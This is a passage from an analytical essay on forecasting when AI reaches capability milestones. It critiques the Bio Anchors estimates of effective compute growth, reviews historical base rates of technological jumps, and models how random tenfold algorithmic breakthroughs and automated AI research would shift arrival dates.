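Bio Anchors underestimated the steady growth in effective compute. Alexander's review cites John Crox, who in 2025 compared the forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it with Epoch AI's data. The two forecasts predicted that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 30%.

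Alexander puts the distance to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it would take 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. The error in the trend therefore shifted the forecast by about ten years, while a single tenfold jump would have brought the date forward by less than two, even at the slower rate. It makes sense to check the trend before adding a term for sudden jumps.

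Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, and she said she had spent less time on this part of her report than on any other. She then lowered the figure because researchers have no score to improve on a task that nobody has yet done. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized her for using single values for such quantities instead of ranges. Her estimate of the required compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, as she told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, but she gave almost no range for the rate of progress, which turned out to matter more.

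The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a newer model. It uses the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete to project when those systems could take over a company's programming. Automated programmers then speed up research, but the compute available for experiments limits the gain. The model runs many simulations with different values for uncertain quantities, which addresses Hobbhahn's complaint. Within each simulation, however, efficiency still follows a smooth path that depends on research effort.

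A smooth model can hide a past breakthrough in its trend. According to Astral Codex Ten, task length began growing faster around 2024, when models started to use more compute on reasoning before they answered. A forecaster who fits a line only to the later data gets a steeper trend and implicitly assumes that whatever caused the speedup will keep producing gains at the same pace.

### How often technologies jump

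A forecaster with little direct evidence can start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. The largest collection of such cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which covers 38 trends in technologies such as bridges, explosives and books. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, with 88 such jumps in all, and fifteen had at least one jump of a hundred years or more.

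Most historical jumps in progress are open to doubt. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, counted only ten events that clearly gave more than a century's progress at once, and five more that clearly gave between ten and a hundred years' progress. She warned that some of the data was unreliable and that the results depended on many judgments. For the longest bridge span, AI Impacts (2015) measured eight jumps, but only five remained when the researchers drew the earlier trend slightly differently.

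The choice of cases also inflates the count. The AI Impacts project began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many from people who answered questions on social media (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this bias with a broader list of 50 technologies. It found 12 with a big jump and gives a guess that about four would survive a closer look. One reply argued that even four might be too many.

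To convert these counts to yearly rates, we need to know how many years the trends cover. If they averaged 100 years each (an invented figure), the ten clear century-sized jumps in 37 trends would give a rate of about 0.3% per trend per year, and all 88 jumps would give about 2%.

The jumps that AI Impacts counts are also much larger than the ones that matter here. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, which at that pace would be a gain of about 59,000-fold. Even Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold estimate for the transformer and its scaling up to 2023 equals only 5.3 years. These base rates show that very large jumps are uncommon but do happen, and are almost no help in estimating how often to expect a tenfold one.

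### Adding jumps to a trend

Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year, with a factor of 3 from algorithms and 4 from hardware and spending. Suppose also that some milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute (an invented target). With no jumps, it arrives after

log 1,000 / log 12 = 2.8 years

Suppose that tenfold jumps come at random, on average once every ten years. If they came at that rate in the past, the measured trend of 12-fold a year already includes them, and adding them to it would count them twice. On average they contribute a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26, a year, so the steady part of the trend is 12/1.26, or 9.5-fold a year.

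The milestone is 3 powers of ten away, and the steady trend covers 0.979 powers of ten a year. Without a jump, arrival takes 3/0.979, or 3.1 years. One jump covers a whole power of ten, and the trend covers the other two in 2/0.979, or 2.0 years. The chance of at least one jump within t years is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is 18% for the first 2.0 years.

| What happens | Chance | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
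| At least one jump in the first 2.0 years | 18% | After 2.0 years, or sooner with a second jump |
| First jump between 2.0 and 3.1 years | 8% | As soon as the jump comes |
| No jump in 3.1 years | 74% | After 3.1 years |

The median moves later, from 2.8 years to 3.1, because in most cases no jump happens and the steady trend is slower than the measured one. The average stays at about 2.8 years. The chance of arrival within 2.1 years changes most, rising from zero to 18%. This matters to anyone who needs time to prepare, such as a government that wants safeguards in place before the milestone.

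A forecaster who doesn't subtract the contribution of past jumps from the measured growth rate counts them twice. In this example, effective compute would then grow about 15-fold a year on average, instead of the measured 12-fold. The forecast without a jump would stay at 2.8 years, and jumps could only shorten it.

The sharp dates come from holding everything else fixed. In practice, the target and the trend are also uncertain, and a developer needs some months to check a new method and train a model with it. These uncertainties make the dates less precise, but the forecast still includes early arrivals.

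### Changing the rate and the size

The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. In every row, total growth still averages 12-fold a year.

| Jumps per year | Size | Steady growth per year | Arrival without a jump | Arrival with one early jump | Chance of a jump by that earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10-fold | 11.2-fold | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 6% |
| 0.1 | 3-fold | 10.8-fold | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 22% |
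| 0.1 | 10-fold | 9.5-fold | 3.1 years | 2.0 years | 18% |
| 0.1 | 100-fold | 7.6-fold | 3.4 years | 1.1 years | 11% |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 6.0-fold | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 54% |

Larger jumps spread the possible dates further apart. With 100-fold jumps, the milestone could arrive in just over a year, but the most likely date is later than in any other row except the last. In the last row, jumps are so common that an early jump is more likely than not, and the median falls to 2.6 years.

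The measured trend also limits how often jumps can occur. If algorithms improve threefold a year in total, jumps cannot have contributed more than that on average unless other methods were getting worse. This limits tenfold jumps to about 0.48 a year and 100-fold jumps to about 0.24.

The historical record does little to narrow down the rate below the ceiling. It isn't clear how many tenfold jumps language models have had in roughly the past decade. The transformer counts as one by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, but Ho and colleagues put its gain at about sevenfold. The occasional private tenfold gains that Amodei reports would add more, if they are real and each came from a single change. The table shows which rates are compatible with zero, one or two jumps in ten years. It leaves out a rate if a count that low, or that high, would have had less than a 5% chance.

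| Jumps seen in ten years | Compatible rates per year | Chance of at least one in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.30 | 0% to 45% |
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.47 | 1% to 61% |
| 2 | 0.036 to 0.63 | 7% to 72% |

One past case is thus compatible with almost any rate of jumps, so it is reasonable to spread the forecast over several rates, as Hobbhahn recommended for Cotra's quantities. Giving equal weight to 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 jumps a year makes the chance of at least one in the next two years 23%, compared with 18% for a fixed rate of 0.1.

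This freedom also makes it easy for forecasters to reach a date they already had in mind. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had shaped Cotra's result, and that she would have adjusted something else if her figure for algorithms had been higher. Alexander came to doubt this, partly because she had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and so had little room to choose. A forecaster who picks a jump rate has much more room. It helps to fix the rate before calculating any dates, and to publish results for a low and a high rate as well.

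### Gains that change with scale

The model gives each jump a fixed size, but some gains grow as developers use more compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method's advantage grew at the same rate and actual compute grew fourfold a year, a tenfold gain would become 17-fold after one year and 29-fold after two. Growth would then be faster for several years after the jump, and a model with fixed jumps would predict too late a date for the milestone.

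Forecasters can make the reverse error if compute stops growing, by assuming that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate. The factor of 3 for algorithms comes from a period when training runs grew quickly, and part of it may have depended on that growth. The doubling times that Forethought found are equal to a factor of 3.3 a year with growth in compute and 1.9 without it. A forecast in which a chip shortage or a government cap stops the growth should therefore also use a lower factor for algorithms.

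### Headlines and clusters

Announcements are poor data for estimating how often jumps happen, so a forecaster should check a claimed gain before counting it. Neither DeepSeek's low training cost in January 2025 nor Magic's claim in September 2026 is a confirmed single jump. Counting both as tenfold jumps would give a rate of more than one a year. Jumps alone would then improve algorithms more than tenfold a year, over three times the assumed trend.

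The model also assumes that one jump doesn't make another more or less likely. The history of deep networks suggests that jumps can cluster. Better starting weights, rectified units, batch normalization and residual connections arrived within about five years, and each made others more useful or easier to test. If tenfold jumps also cluster, a forecast should give more probability to both long periods with no jumps and short periods with several. Right after a confirmed jump, the chance of another would be higher than average.

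Yudkowsky suggested that a slower trend could make a jump more likely, because researchers look harder for new methods when the current ones stop yielding gains. A slower trend could also make a jump less likely, since lower profits would leave less money for the large runs that reveal a new method's value. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, so a cautious forecaster would try both assumptions.

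A breakthrough might also change how much progress is needed. The 1,000-fold distance is based on today's methods, so it would no longer apply if a new method learned much as people do. A jump model only partly answers this part of Yudkowsky's objection. A forecast could allow for it by adding a small chance of a jump large enough to cover the whole distance, and reporting that chance separately because so little evidence supports any particular number.

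### Could AI researchers find jumps more often?

If AI systems do more of the research, the past rate may no longer apply. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models could greatly speed up code for training a language model. Automated research should do best on this kind of task, because the program already works, each attempt takes little time, and progress is easy to measure by timing the code. But faster code mostly makes better use of the chips, and those gains are limited. The result is good evidence that AI can produce many small improvements, but weaker evidence that it can invent an architecture as important as the transformer.

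Forethought and its critics disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated researchers. The critics point out that researchers need chips to test ideas, and that more ideas don't produce more chips. Sanderson and colleagues found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, which supports the critics. Researchers at Forethought, including Davidson, reply that AI systems could choose experiments better and learn more from small models, and that each gain in efficiency reduces the compute that later experiments need.

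Waiting for experiments limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for thinking and programming and six for waiting for experiments (invented figures). If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so the same chips support at most 1.6 times as many projects. If efficiency jumps became more frequent in the same proportion, their rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.16 a year, and the chance of at least one in the first two years would rise from 18% to 27%. Better-chosen experiments would raise that chance further by shortening the six weeks.

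Automated researchers would probably find some kinds of flaw more easily than others. Badly scaled starting weights, a faulty average in training software and an unsuitable number format all took little compute to test once someone had the idea. Automated researchers could check for enormous numbers of such mistakes. A method that helps only in very large models is much harder to find this way.

The jump model should subtract only the past rate of jumps from the trend. If that rate doubles from now on, the steady trend stays at 9.5-fold, because the past trend did not include the extra jumps, but the chance of an early jump rises from 18% to 34%.

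Faster ordinary progress could matter more than extra jumps. With the contribution of jumps subtracted, algorithms improve about 2.4-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of that progress, they would improve by 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.7-fold a year, and the milestone would arrive after 2.2 years without a jump. A forecaster who expects automated research to work well should therefore adjust the steady trend before the jump rate.

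### Signs that should change the estimate

Different kinds of news bear on different numbers in the model.

| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| Independent groups reproduce a tenfold gain at several scales, including a large one | Multiply current effective compute by the gain for developers who can use it, and raise the rate |
| A new method's loss falls more steeply with compute than the transformer's, over a wide range of scales | Let the size of the jump grow with compute |
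| Several laboratories match year-old models with far less than a third of the compute | Raise the steady trend, unless one change explains most of the gain |
| An AI system proposes a new learning method that also works in a large run | Raise the future rate |
| Well-funded attempts to learn from much less data fail in fair tests | Lower the rate for that kind of breakthrough |
| Years pass without a confirmed jump | Lower the rate slowly |

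The three equally weighted rates give a 23% chance of at least one jump in the next two years. If two years pass without one, the low rate becomes more credible and the chance for the following two years falls to about 20%. The fall is small because even a rate of 0.3 jumps a year would produce two years without a jump more than half the time, so such a period is weak evidence against breakthroughs. If exactly one confirmed jump comes in those first two years, the chance for the following two rises to about 33%.

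The absence of public news is even weaker evidence, because a company may keep a new method secret. Outsiders might first see its effects, such as a model that improves much more than its training compute would explain, or a sudden fall in the price of training a model of a given ability. Both could have other causes, including better training text and training on a stronger model's answers, so a forecaster should raise the rate only a little until someone identifies the method and tests it.
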